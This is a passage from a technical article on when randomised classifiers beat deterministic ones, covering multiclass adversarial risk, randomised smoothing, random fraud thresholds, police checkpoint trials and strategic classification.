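Thresholds on a single score form a closed family, since meeting two limits is the same as meeting the stricter one. Straight lines do not, because two half-planes intersect in a wedge, which a single line can't bound. The set of all classifiers, restricted only by a technical condition, is also closed. Theorists usually work with this set, which explains why they often find that randomisation is unnecessary. Neural networks of a fixed size are generally not closed, but several networks followed by a vote count form one larger network. So even if a mixture of small networks beats each of its members, a larger deterministic network might do as well.

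### Three or more labels

With two labels, a single number describes what the classifier does at each point, and the attacker wants to raise or lower that number. With three labels, the classifier can be wrong in two ways, and the best change against one version of the rule may be useless against another, so step 2 of the proof fails.

The standard counterexample, from *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022), has three equally likely inputs with three different labels. The attacker can move any two of them to a common point, but not all three. For example, the inputs could be the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and the attacker could move each input by up to 0.55. Any two corners can meet halfway, at a distance of 0.5, but all three cannot meet even at the centre, which is 0.577 from each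 corner.

Wherever two of the three inputs can meet, a deterministic classifier has to choose one label, so it gets at least one of the two inputs wrong. It can therefore protect at most one of the three inputs, and its risk is at least ⅔. A randomised classifier can choose between the two possible labels with equal probability at each meeting point, and give the obvious label elsewhere. Moving an input to a meeting point then succeeds half of the time, so the risk is ½. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move each input to either of its two meeting points with equal probability. Both labels are then equally likely at each meeting point, so any guess is wrong at least half of the time.

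Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that the best randomised classifier here is an even mixture of six deterministic ones. Each of the six ranks the three labels in a different order and, at a meeting point, gives the label it ranks higher. All six label every unaltered input correctly, and each has a risk of ⅔ under attack. In this case, randomising lowers the adversarial risk from ⅔ to ½ without lowering clean accuracy, and no deterministic rule can match it, however complex.

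Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, extended this example to any finite set of inputs. Two inputs conflict if they have different labels and the attacker can move both to the same point. A deterministic classifier can protect a set of inputs only if no two of them conflict, so its lowest possible risk is 1 minus the largest total probability of such a set. A randomised classifier can protect each input with a probability between 0 and 1, provided that these probabilities add up to at most 1 for any group of conflicting inputs that the attacker can move to the same point. Finding the best deterministic classifier is a set packing problem, and finding the best randomised one is a fractional set packing problem. The difference in risk between these two classifiers is the randomisation gap.

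If five equally likely inputs all have different labels and form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours, a deterministic classifier can protect two of them, for a risk of 3/5. A randomised classifier can protect each with probability ½, for a risk of ½, which is 1/10 lower.

In general, the gap can be positive only if the conflicts contain at least one of these patterns:

- a group of inputs that are all in conflict with one another but cannot all meet at one point, such as the triangle;
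- a ring of five or more inputs, odd in number, in which only neighbours are in conflict;
- the reverse of such a ring, in which each input is in conflict with all the others except its neighbours.

None of these can occur with two labels. Three inputs cannot all have different labels, and labels must alternate around a ring of conflicts, so the ring has an even number of inputs. This confirms, for finite data, that randomisation is unnecessary with two labels.

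Even with more labels, the presence of one of the patterns does not guarantee that randomisation helps. If one input in the ring of five has 90 per cent of the probability and the others have 2.5 per cent each, the best strategy protects the common input and one that is not next to it. The risk is 7.5 per cent with or without randomisation. Deciding in general whether the gap between the deterministic and randomised risks reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so an efficient method for large data sets is unlikely.

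How we measure changes also matters. Image researchers often let the attacker change every pixel by up to ε, so the attacker's reach around each image is a box. If every two boxes in a group overlap, they all share a point, so the triangle cannot occur and only the ring patterns remain.

In the cases that most favour randomisation, the gap between deterministic and randomised risk approaches ½. Suppose there are K equally likely inputs with K different labels, and an adversary can move any two of them, but no three, to the same point. A deterministic classifier can protect at best one input, for a risk of 1 − 1/K, while a randomised one can achieve ½. With ten labels, the risks are 0.9 and 0.5. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct such inputs by placing each at distance 1 from the origin along its own axis, so the number of dimensions grows with the number of labels.

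All of these examples are artificial, and the patterns are probably rare in collections of photographs. A conflict requires two images of different things to be so similar that changes too small for a person to notice can make them identical. Without conflicts, a perfect deterministic classifier exists in principle and the gap is zero. Trained mixtures did gain a few percentage points on photographs, but this is probably because the individual networks were limited, and better networks would probably not need chance.

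### Randomised smoothing

If the owner adds random noise to each input before classifying it, the deterministic counterpart is a vote over many noisy copies. The vote accepts an input if the classifier accepts more than a share α of the copies. Randomised smoothing is the special case α = ½, so by the theorem, for two labels, a smoothed classifier with a suitable α is at least as robust as one that classifies a single noisy copy.

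If a classifier takes a majority vote over an image's noisy copies instead of labelling one randomly drawn copy, an attack on that image either always fails or always succeeds. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 90 per cent of the copies, and an attack can reduce this to 60 per cent. Under attack, a single draw is then wrong 40 per cent of the time, while the vote is still always right. If the attack can reduce the share to 45 per cent, a single draw is wrong 55 per cent of the time and the vote is always wrong.

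Voting also makes it possible to prove how far an attacker has to move an input to change the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the exact distance for Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value independently according to a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote cannot change as long as the attacker moves the input by less than

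r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius r is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, the radius rises to about 1.16. The radius is a straight-line distance on a scale where full brightness is 1, so an attacker who can move an image a distance of 1 could change one pixel across its full range, or a thousand pixels by 8/255 each.

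The proof is based on the most easily fooled classifier with a given p_A. With two labels, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the input by a distance s reduces the share of copies with the correct label from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a move of 0.5 leaves at least 61 per cent of the copies correct, and the share reaches one half at 0.64. The owner can't rule out this classifier from p_A and p_B alone, so those two values can't guarantee a larger radius. The formula holds for any underlying classifier and any number of labels. A stronger attack such as ARC can lower a measured accuracy, but no attack within the certified radius can change the vote.

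Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the vote labels correctly and whose certificate extends at least that far. The table shows it in per cent for a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet photographs. At radius 0, it equals the clean accuracy.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
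| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 | 12 |

More noise extends the certificates but makes the images harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 83 to 47 per cent as σ rose from 0.12 to 1. These results date from 2019, when smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on ImageNet. They illustrate the trade-off, not what the best certified classifiers achieve now.

The zeros in the table come from sampling. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of an invalid certificate. Even if every copy receives the same label, this sample can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

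Labelling an image without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds and was right 65 per cent of the time at σ = 0.25. The procedure gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12 per cent of images with 100 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image almost as far as the certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied and the system often gives no answer.

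A vote over a limited number of fresh noisy copies is still slightly random, since a different set of copies could change a close result. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) removes this randomness by drawing the noise once in advance and using the same draws for every input. With high probability, the resulting deterministic classifier has a loss close to the original randomised classifier's, and the number of draws it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has.

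## Random thresholds against attackers who stay just below the limit

The proof that some fixed threshold does as well as a random one assumes that attackers can lower an order's score without giving anything up. In practice, a thief who wants to look less suspicious often has to steal less, and someone guessing passwords has to guess more slowly to pass for a forgetful user. When attackers have to make such sacrifices to stay below the limit, a random threshold can do better than any fixed one, even with only two labels.

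Suppose a bank blocks every card payment above 500. A thief who knows the limit, or finds it by probing, can safely spend 499, so the bank blocks only honest customers with large purchases and thieves who have not yet learned the limit. If the bank lowers the limit to 300, the thief spends 299 instead, and many more honest customers are blocked. Now suppose the bank draws a new limit for each payment, uniformly between 300 and 500. A payment of 400 is blocked half of the time and one of 499 nearly always. If the thief loses nothing when a payment is blocked, the expected gain is 300 from trying to spend 300, 200 from trying to spend 400 and about 2.50 from trying to spend 499. The thief's best choice is 300, so the random limit reduces thefts about as much as a fixed limit of 300 would, but most honest payments between 300 and 500 still have a fair chance of passing.

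### A fraudster with two choices

If the bank can also punish the fraudster, it may be able to prevent the theft altogether. Suppose a fraudster can take 50, take 100 or stay away. A lenient threshold flags only thefts of 100 and causes no false alarms. A strict threshold flags both amounts but costs the owner 30 in false alarms. A flagged theft fails and the fraudster loses 50, for example because the bank closes an account that was expensive to set up. The owner does not receive this money.

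| | Fraudster stays away | Fraudster takes 50 | Fraudster takes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's gain, lenient threshold | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Fraudster's gain, strict threshold | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| Owner's cost, lenient threshold | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Owner's cost, strict threshold | 30 | 30 | 30 |

An owner who is always lenient loses 50 to the fraudster, while one who is always strict keeps the fraudster away but loses 30 to false alarms.

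Now suppose the owner is strict with probability q and announces q in advance. Taking 100 always fails. Taking 50 succeeds with probability 1 − q, so the fraudster expects to gain 50·(1 − q) − 50·q = 50 − 100q. This is positive when q is below ½, so the fraudster takes 50, and the owner's expected cost is 50·(1 − q) + 30·q = 50 − 20q, which falls only from 50 to 40 as q approaches ½. Just above ½, the fraudster does better by staying away, and the owner's expected cost drops to 30q. At q = 0.51, it is 15.30, about half the cost of always being strict.

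The averaging argument from the previous section does not apply here because the fraudster's response depends on the probabilities. An owner who set the threshold by tossing a coin and then told the fraudster the result would pay 50 or 30, an average of 40. If the result stays secret, the owner pays only about 15 because the fraudster stays away even when the filter is lenient.

### How often the owner has to be strict

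The same calculation works for any gain x and penalty P. If the filter flags the theft with probability q, the fraudster expects to gain (1 − q)·x − q·P. This is zero or less when

q ≥ x / (x + P).

With a penalty of 50, the filter has to flag a theft of 50 half the time to deter it, and a theft of 100 two-thirds of the time. If the penalty were 450, being strict a tenth of the time would deter the theft of 50, and the false alarms would cost only 3.

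If the fraudster can choose any amount, the owner needs a distribution of thresholds that flags each amount with at least the deterring probability. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, prove that the best distribution sometimes consists of infinitely many thresholds. With a finite number, the probability of a flag rises in steps. To deter every amount, the steps must never fall below the curve x/(x + P), so they lie above it in most places, which causes false alarms that deter nobody. This waste is small with enough thresholds, and Lisý and colleagues calculate that about 120 bring the owner within 5 per cent of the optimum in games like those they studied.

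If P is 0, the deterring probability is 1. In the example with two amounts, the fraudster then takes 50 whenever there is any chance of success, so the owner's cost is 50 − 20q for every q. This cost is lowest, at 30, when q = 1, so the owner should always be strict and gains nothing by randomising. A fraudster who can retry for free with a new account is in much the same position as one who faces no penalty.

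### Limiting thefts that the owner cannot deter

The bank that drew its limit between 300 and 500 did benefit from randomising, although its thieves had nothing to lose. It did not try to deter them. It only made large thefts no more attractive than smaller ones. To keep the fraudster's expected gain from a theft of x down to some amount G, the filter has to flag it with probability

q ≥ (x − G) / (x + P).

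Deterrence is the case G = 0. If P = 0, the formula becomes 1 − G/x, so the filter lets amounts up to G pass and flags larger amounts with a probability that rises with x.

Suppose P is 0 and that flagging every payment of 100 costs 20 in false alarms, while flagging every payment of 50 costs a further 60. Flagging nothing costs the owner the 100 that the fraudster takes. Flagging only the 100s costs 70, made up of 20 in false alarms and the theft of 50, and flagging everything costs 80 in false alarms. But if the owner flags half of the 100s at random and none of the 50s, trying for 100 brings the fraudster 50 on average, no more than taking 50 for certain. The owner then loses 50 to the fraudster and 10 to false alarms, a total of 60, which is less than any fixed rule costs. Randomising could not reduce the owner's losses in the earlier example, because both thresholds already flagged every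 theft of 100 and the lenient one did so at no cost.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, prove that no classifier does better than a rule of this form when the attacker gains whatever the owner loses to the attack. They illustrated this with the amounts of 284,807 payments that European cardholders made in 2013, replacing the real frauds with a simulated attacker who risked no penalty. The results depend heavily on the cost of blocking an honest payment. When this cost was 0.6 per cent of the amount, the best rule flagged about 90 per cent of 700-euro payments, limiting the attacker's average gain to about 70 euros. When it was 7.4 per cent, the rule flagged only about 10 per cent of them, and the average gain rose to about 630 euros.

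An attacker may also keep the proceeds after being caught. The developer of a malicious app, for example, earns money until the app store removes it. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, model attackers who always keep the reward r of an attack but pay a fixed cost c if detected, such as the loss of future earnings. An attacker detected with probability q expects r − q·c. The attacker gains nothing by increasing the reward from r₁ to r₂ if the probability of detection rises by (r₂ − r₁)/c, so the owner should draw the threshold at r₂ with this probability. In one of their examples, the rewards run from 0 to 100 in steps of 1 and detection costs 120, so the owner draws each threshold in the middle of the range with probability 1/120.

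These thresholds apply to the attacker's reward, not to an estimate of how likely an input is to be an attack. Dritsoula and colleagues let the owner choose any classifier and prove that thresholds on the reward are enough. A standard method such as logistic regression draws a straight boundary through the data without taking the attacker's reward into account, so much of the behaviour it flags can be behaviour that would gain the attacker little.

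In equilibrium, the attacker imitates honest users over most of the range where the owner randomises, choosing each level of reward in proportion to how often honest users behave the same way. If the attacker used some level more often than that, the owner could gain by flagging it every time.

### Choosing a point on the ROC curve

Owners usually set a threshold using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of attacks flagged (the true positive rate) against the share of legitimate events flagged (the false positive rate) at every possible threshold. A stricter threshold raises both rates. The usual advice is to choose the operating point (a point on the curve) with the lowest expected loss, given how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does. This advice assumes that attacks stay as they were when the curve was measured. Once attackers know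 the threshold and stay just below it, the measured true positive rate no longer applies to them.

Lisý and colleagues modelled this as a game between a network's owner and an attacker trying to guess passwords. The owner chooses a threshold, and the attacker chooses how many passwords to try per second. A higher rate brings a larger reward if the attack goes unnoticed, but if the rate exceeds the threshold, the owner blocks the attacker's internet address. The owner also faces other attackers who do not adapt. The ROC curves came from a real intrusion detection system, but the adapting attackers were simulated. The strongest attack was worth about 10 to them, and they lost only 2 if their address was blocked. By the deterrence formula, the owner would have to catch an attack worth 10 with probability 0.83 to prevent it, so in most cases the owner lost less by making attackers settle for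 weaker attacks.

Lisý and colleagues compared random thresholds with the best fixed threshold on 34 ROC curves. When the owner committed to the probabilities and the attacker then responded (the Stackelberg equilibrium), randomising reduced the owner's expected loss by 5 to 20 per cent, averaging 15. When both sides chose at the same time (the Nash equilibrium), the reduction was 0.5 to 14 per cent, averaging 9.

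The fraud example shows why commitment is valuable. Once the fraudster stays away, the owner would rather always be lenient and save the cost of false alarms, but then the fraudster would return. In the only equilibrium without commitment, the owner is strict half of the time and the fraudster takes 50 with probability 0.6. Being lenient then costs the owner 0.6 × 50 = 30, the same as being strict, so randomising without commitment is no better than always being strict. Commitment makes no difference to the owner's payoff in the model by Dritsoula and colleagues, because they assume that the owner gains whatever the attacker loses on detection. The attacker's most profitable attack is then also the most harmful to the owner, as in a zero-sum game.

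The 15 per cent average can also come with many more false alarms. In one example from Lisý and colleagues, the owner used a lenient threshold 54 per cent of the time, but 13.5 per cent of the time used one that flagged nearly 80 per cent of legitimate events. This made attackers cut the strength of their attacks by more than half. It also added more than ten percentage points to the average false positive rate, which few operators would accept unless false alarms were very easy to handle.

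A simple distribution can provide most of the benefit. Lisý and colleagues found that mixing the best fixed threshold with just one stricter threshold could reduce losses substantially. As they raised the attacker's penalty from 0.1 to 20, the owner needed the stricter threshold less often, as the deterrence formula predicts. When the penalty was 5 or more, the attacker gave up completely if the owner used a very strict threshold often enough.

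Engineers already randomise between thresholds when an ROC curve has a dip. Choosing at random between two thresholds, one on either side of the dip, can give a higher average true positive rate for the same false positive rate. Lisý and colleagues point out that this calculation is wrong when attackers adapt. Attackers may choose a different attack strength against the mixture than against a fixed threshold in the dip, and the added damage may exceed what the higher detection rate prevents.

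### What happens if the owner misjudges the attacker

Owners who are unsure of the penalty should be strict somewhat more often than their estimate requires, because a small error can make fraud profitable again. Suppose the owner believes that the penalty is 50 and is strict 51 per cent of the time, but the penalty is really 40. The fraudster then expects to gain about 4 by taking 50, and the owner's cost rises from 15.30 to 39.80, which is more than the 30 it would cost to be strict every time. Being strict 60 per cent of the time would cost 18 and deter any fraudster whose penalty is at least 34.

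Attackers also differ, whereas Lisý and colleagues assume that all attackers who adapt have the same rewards and penalties. Suppose the fraudster in the example has nothing to lose with probability w, and otherwise faces the penalty of 50. Being strict slightly more than half the time then costs the owner about 15 + 25w, because a fraudster with nothing to lose always tries, and succeeds about half the time. This is below 30 if w is less than 0.6, so randomising can still be worthwhile when a large minority of fraudsters cannot be deterred.

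Roussillon and Loiseau allow for several types of attacker, each with its own gains and losses. For each type, the owner sets a limit on the expected gain and calculates how likely a flag must be to enforce it. The filter then uses the highest of these probabilities. The owner has to know each type's gains and losses, but can learn from labelled data how common the types are and how honest users behave. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) presents a method that instead infers the attackers' preferences from data, then randomises the decisions.

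In the model by Dritsoula and colleagues, both sides know all the payoffs. If the owner has these right, the equilibrium mixture guarantees the owner a minimum expected payoff, even against an irrational attacker or an automated script. The owner can lose some of this protection by trying to exploit an attacker's ignorance. In one of their simulations, the owner of a network added a second feature to the classifier, which measured how many of a user's connection attempts failed. The owner did better while the attacker did not know about the feature, and worse again after the attacker found out and the owner kept using the same rule. When both sides knew about the feature, it still helped, but much less than it had as a secret.

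The owner also has to know whether attackers aim at particular classifiers. Vorobeychik and Li consider two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs, where the owner uses the less accurate one with probability p. A targeted attacker designs an input to get past one of the two. Vorobeychik and Li assume that this input always gets past the classifier it was designed for, and gets past the other with probability 1 − Δ. Aiming at the less accurate classifier therefore succeeds with probability 1 − Δ + pΔ, and aiming at the more accurate one with probability 1 − pΔ. The attacker picks the target with the higher chance of success, and that chance is lowest when p = ½. So the owner should use each classifier half the time, however much they differ in accuracy, and the attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

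An indiscriminate attacker, by contrast, causes errors across a broad range of inputs. The attack does about as much damage whichever classifier the owner draws, so Vorobeychik and Li find that the owner should usually use the more accurate classifier alone. Suppose the two classifiers have error rates of 4 and 10 per cent and disagree on 10 per cent of inputs. Mixing them evenly reduces a targeted attacker's success rate from 100 to 95 per cent. But if an indiscriminate attack turns 20 per cent of correct decisions into errors, mixing raises the error rate from 23.2 per cent with the more accurate classifier alone to 25.6 per cent.

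Even the small gain against targeted attacks requires that the attacker cannot find an input that gets past both classifiers. Thresholds on a single score never meet this requirement, so random thresholds rely on making it burdensome to stay below the strict limit rather than on making the attacker guess.

### Evidence from checkpoints and inspections

Dritsoula and colleagues compare their model to the inspection game, an older problem in which a customs inspector tries to catch a smuggler. Field experiments have tested unpredictable inspections, but they varied the place or time of the checks rather than a threshold on a score.

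*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of checkpoints for drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Some police stations always put their checkpoint at the best location, and others rotated it among three locations. The rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17 per cent and night deaths by 25 per cent, while the fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers learned where the checks were and changed their behaviour, much as a fraudster learns to stay under a fixed limit. The trial's registry entry (Banerjee, 2017) estimates that the best policy would place half the checks on roads that had less crime to begin with. Similarly, an owner who randomises a threshold must sometimes use settings that would be inferior if attackers did not adapt.

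Some of the drunk driving may have moved to other times instead of stopping. CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a summary of the trial from a research centre on crime policy, mentions signs that daytime accidents rose in the areas with rotating checkpoints. It also notes that rotating checkpoints worked better when police held them two or three times a week rather than once.

In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) ran a randomised trial in Chile of audits of vendors who sold fish illegally, and sent mystery shoppers to find out what the vendors were really selling. Audits were less effective when they were predictable or very frequent, because vendors then learned faster how to avoid the fines. Each check deters people but also lets them learn how the checks work, so an owner who randomises a threshold may lose some of the benefit by giving attackers too many chances to observe it.

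The drivers and fish vendors were local people the authorities could find and punish. Online fraudsters with stolen cards and disposable accounts have much less to lose, so the same degree of unpredictability would probably deter fewer of them.

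## People who change their features at a cost

The fraudsters in the previous section weighed a gain against the risk of a penalty. People who apply for a loan or a university place, by contrast, usually bear the cost of their efforts in advance, whether or not they are accepted. For example, they might open extra credit cards to improve a credit score, or take a course to prepare for an admissions test. In strategic classification, people change their features whenever the better chance of acceptance is worth more than the cost. The theory assumes that these changes do not make anyone better qualified.

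In the fraud examples only the fraudsters adapted, but here qualified people change their features too. A random rule that discourages manipulation can therefore help or harm the classifier's owner, depending on who would otherwise have manipulated their features.

### Making the climb not worth its cost

In Braverman and Garg's simplest example, half of the applicants are unqualified and have a feature value of 1, and the other half are qualified and have a value of 2. Moving from 1 to 2 costs half the value of acceptance, and moving down is free. If the owner accepts only people at 2, everyone at 1 moves to 2, so the rule accepts everybody and is right half of the time. Accepting everyone or rejecting everyone is also right half of the time, so no deterministic rule has an accuracy above 0.5.

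Now suppose the owner accepts everyone at 2 and accepts each person at 1 with probability 0.5. Moving up raises the chance of acceptance by 0.5, which is no more than the cost of moving, so nobody moves. The owner judges all the qualified people and half of the unqualified ones correctly, for an accuracy of 0.75.

If moving up costs k, where k is less than 1, the owner can set the two acceptance probabilities k apart, and the best possible accuracy is (1 + k)/2. With k = 0.1 this is only 0.55, so randomness helps little when k is small. If k is 1 or more, nobody at 1 would move even if acceptance were certain, and a deterministic rule is perfect. The owner also needs a good estimate of k. If the owner accepts people at 1 half of the time but the move really costs 0.45, they all move and accuracy drops to 0.5. Accepting them with probability 0.6 would lower the intended accuracy from 0.75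 to 0.7, but would keep them from moving even if the cost were as low as 0.4.

A deterministic rule fails here because the owner cannot raise the threshold above 2. Braverman and Garg compare this to judging people's intelligence by how many books they keep in their study. As books get cheaper, the owner has to demand more of them, until the required number no longer fits in the room. If the scale had gone higher, the owner might have found a threshold low enough for qualified people to reach but too high for unqualified people.

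Randomness can also help when some moves are free. In another of their examples, a third of the people are at each of the values 1, 2 and 3, and only those at 1 are unqualified. Moving between 1 and 2 is free, and moving from either to 3 costs 0.9. No deterministic rule can treat people at 1 and 2 differently. But if the owner accepts everyone at 3, nobody at 2 and a tenth of those at 1, people at 2 will move to 3, while people at 1 will stay because moving would raise their chance of acceptance by only 0.9, which is no more than the cost. The accuracy is about 0.97, compared with at most 0.67 for any rule that never gives a higher feature value a lower chance of acceptance.

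This rule is accurate because it makes a third of the population, all of them qualified, spend 0.9 each to prove they are qualified. Braverman and Garg define the cost of strategy as the amount qualified people spend on changing their features, averaged over the whole population. A rule's efficiency is its accuracy minus the cost of strategy. In the last example, the cost of strategy is 0.3 and the efficiency is about 0.67, the same as for accepting everyone.

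### The most efficient rule

Braverman and Garg prove that there is always a most efficient rule under which nobody gains by changing their feature. They assume that people differ in a single feature, that moving to a less qualified value is free, and that a direct move never costs more than the same move in stages. Under such a rule, moving from one value to another raises the chance of acceptance by no more than the cost of the move.

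The proof starts with any rule f and replaces it with another:

1. The new rule accepts a person at x with probability g(x) = max over y of [f(y) − c(x, y)], where c(x, y) is the cost of moving from x to y. This is the best net payoff that the person could have achieved under f.
2. Nobody gains by moving under the new rule. A person at x could always have moved to x′ first and then done whatever was best from there, so the payoffs at x and x′ differ by no more than the cost of moving between them.
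3. The new rule accepts unqualified people no more often than the old one did, so it makes no more errors on them.
4. Qualified people may have a lower chance of acceptance than before, but the reduction is never larger than the amount they used to spend on moving. Efficiency counts both equally, so it cannot fall.

In the example from the first section, features run from 1 to 100 and people are qualified from 50 upwards. Suppose each step up costs ⅓ and one per cent of the population is at each value. The table compares the deterministic threshold at 52, the rule that replaces it in the proof, and the most efficient rule.

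| Feature value | Threshold at 52 | Replacement: chance of acceptance | Most efficient: chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (unqualified) | stays, fails | 0 | 0 |
| 49 (unqualified) | stays, fails | 0 | 1/3 |
| 50 (qualified) | pays 2/3, passes | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 51 (qualified) | pays 1/3, passes | 2/3 | 1 |
| 52 (qualified) | passes | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 99% | 99.33% |
| Efficiency | 99% | 99% | 99.33% |

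Under the replacement rule, people at 50 and 51 no longer spend money to be accepted, but their chance of acceptance falls by an equal amount. Lowering the whole slope by one step then improves efficiency, because it splits the errors between the two sides of the true boundary. People at 50 also do better. Under the threshold rule, they paid ⅔ for certain acceptance, a net payoff of ⅓. Now they pay nothing and have a ⅔ chance of acceptance.

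An owner who cares only about accuracy would still choose the threshold at 52, which makes no errors. Braverman and Garg note that their theorem fails if the owner gives a qualified person's spending less than full weight (below 1). In this example, the threshold is better than the gradual rule whenever the weight is below ⅔. So the case for chance depends partly on whether the owner cares about other people's spending.

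The best achievable efficiency never falls when changing features becomes harder, because any rule that gave people no reason to change them before still gives them none.

### Why the threshold theorem does not rule this out

The two-value example is consistent with the theorem that, with two labels, some fixed threshold does at least as well as a random one, because that theorem is about adversarial risk.

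The random rule in that example is an even mixture of accepting everyone and accepting only people at 2. An attacker who can move anyone between the two values for free would put the unqualified people at 2, where they always pass, and the qualified people at 1, where they fail half the time. The mixture's adversarial risk is therefore 0.75. Its two members have risks of 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75, as the theorem requires. Against this attacker, accepting everyone is better than the mixture.

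When people bear the cost of changing their features, each classifier in the mixture has a strategic risk of 0.5, but the mixture has a risk of 0.25. As with the fraudster who could be deterred, the averaging argument fails because behaviour depends on the probabilities. A person at 1 moves if the strict rule is certain to apply, but not if it has only an even chance of applying.

### The temptation to stop randomising

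The owner faces the same commitment problem here as with the fraudster. In the two-value example, once everyone has stayed put, accepting only people at 2 would raise accuracy from 0.75 to 1. But applicants who expected this would move, and accuracy would drop to 0.5.

Braverman and Garg prove that this problem is unavoidable in their model. If a random rule is more accurate than every deterministic one, some other rule would be even more accurate once people have responded. This is because an owner who is free to choose would randomise only where accepting and rejecting are equally accurate, so the people who end up at that feature value must be as likely to be qualified as not. A deterministic rule that rejects everyone there is at least as accurate as the random one, even after people adjust to it.

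Commitment is harder when several institutions choose among the same applicants. One college has little influence on whether students take preparation courses, so it has little reason to keep randomising for the benefit of all. The right probabilities also depend on the number of institutions. If an applicant at 1 needs only one loan, should get it half the time, and can ask two lenders, each lender has to accept with probability 0.29 instead of 0.5, so the lenders would have to coordinate. In some settings the law may also forbid giving different answers to people with identical features.

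### Making the features noisier

Braverman and Garg suggest moving the randomness from the decision to the information the owner receives. Each person has a private signal, such as their expected score on an admissions test, and the owner sees only a noisy version of it, such as their score on the day. People can spend money or effort to raise the signal, but they cannot control the noise.

In this version of the two-value example, people with a signal of 2 always show the feature 2, while people with a signal of 1 show 1 or 2 with equal probability. The owner uses a deterministic rule that accepts everyone who shows a 2. People with a signal of 1 already pass half of the time, so it isn't worth paying 0.5 to raise their signal, and accuracy is again 0.75.

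This time, the owner has no reason to abandon the rule. Two-thirds of the people who show a 2 are qualified, so accepting them is the best decision, and nobody who shows a 1 is qualified. The owner would still gain by secretly obtaining the exact signals, so the temptation is now to collect better data rather than to break the rule. Braverman and Garg argue that it is easier to commit to restricting the available information than to ignoring relevant information after receiving it.

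They also calculate how much normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, is enough to stop manipulation. Someone with signal y facing a threshold τ is accepted with probability Φ((y − τ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability rises fastest at the threshold, by 1/(σ·√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ, per unit of signal. If each unit costs at least that fraction of the value of acceptance, nobody gains by changing their signal. For example, if raising an expected test score by one point costs 2 per cent of the value of acceptance, a standard deviation of 20 points is enough to stop all manipulation.

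With enough noise, differences in people's costs stop affecting the outcome. Braverman and Garg give an example in which two equally qualified groups face somewhat different costs, and the owner has to use one deterministic rule for both. Without noise, the most accurate rule makes more errors on the smaller group, whether its costs are higher or lower. Adding enough noise makes the error rates equal and in some cases also improves the owner's overall accuracy.

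The noise destroys information about everyone, though, including people who would never have manipulated their features. If manipulation already costs too much to affect the classifier's results, adding noise can only reduce accuracy.

### Mixing rules that look at different features

Braverman and Garg's results concern a single feature. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, claim a more general advantage for randomising, with rules that use any number of features. If two equally good rules rely on different features, applicants who do not know which rule the owner will draw must either prepare for one or change enough features to satisfy both.

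They define a best response to a rule as a way of changing features that gives people the highest payoff, and state two conditions:

- The best deterministic rule in the owner's family still makes errors.
- At least two rules in the family share this lowest strategic risk, and no way of changing features is a best response to both.

Their theorem states that the best randomised classifier then has a strictly lower strategic risk than any single rule. They also observe, correctly, that its risk can never be higher, because the owner can put all the probability on one rule. But the theorem is false, as an example shows.

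Suppose everyone has two features, which start at (0, 0), and 90 per cent of people are qualified. As in Geary and Gouk's model, acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so certain acceptance is worth 2 more to someone who would otherwise be rejected. The family contains only two rules. One accepts people whose first feature is 1, and the other accepts people whose second feature is 1. Raising either feature from 0 to 1 costs 1.5.

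If the owner uses the first rule alone, everyone raises the first feature, because the gain of 2 exceeds the cost of 1.5. The rule then accepts everyone, including the 10 per cent who are unqualified, so its error is 10 per cent. The second rule has the same error, but people respond best to it by raising the other feature, so both conditions hold.

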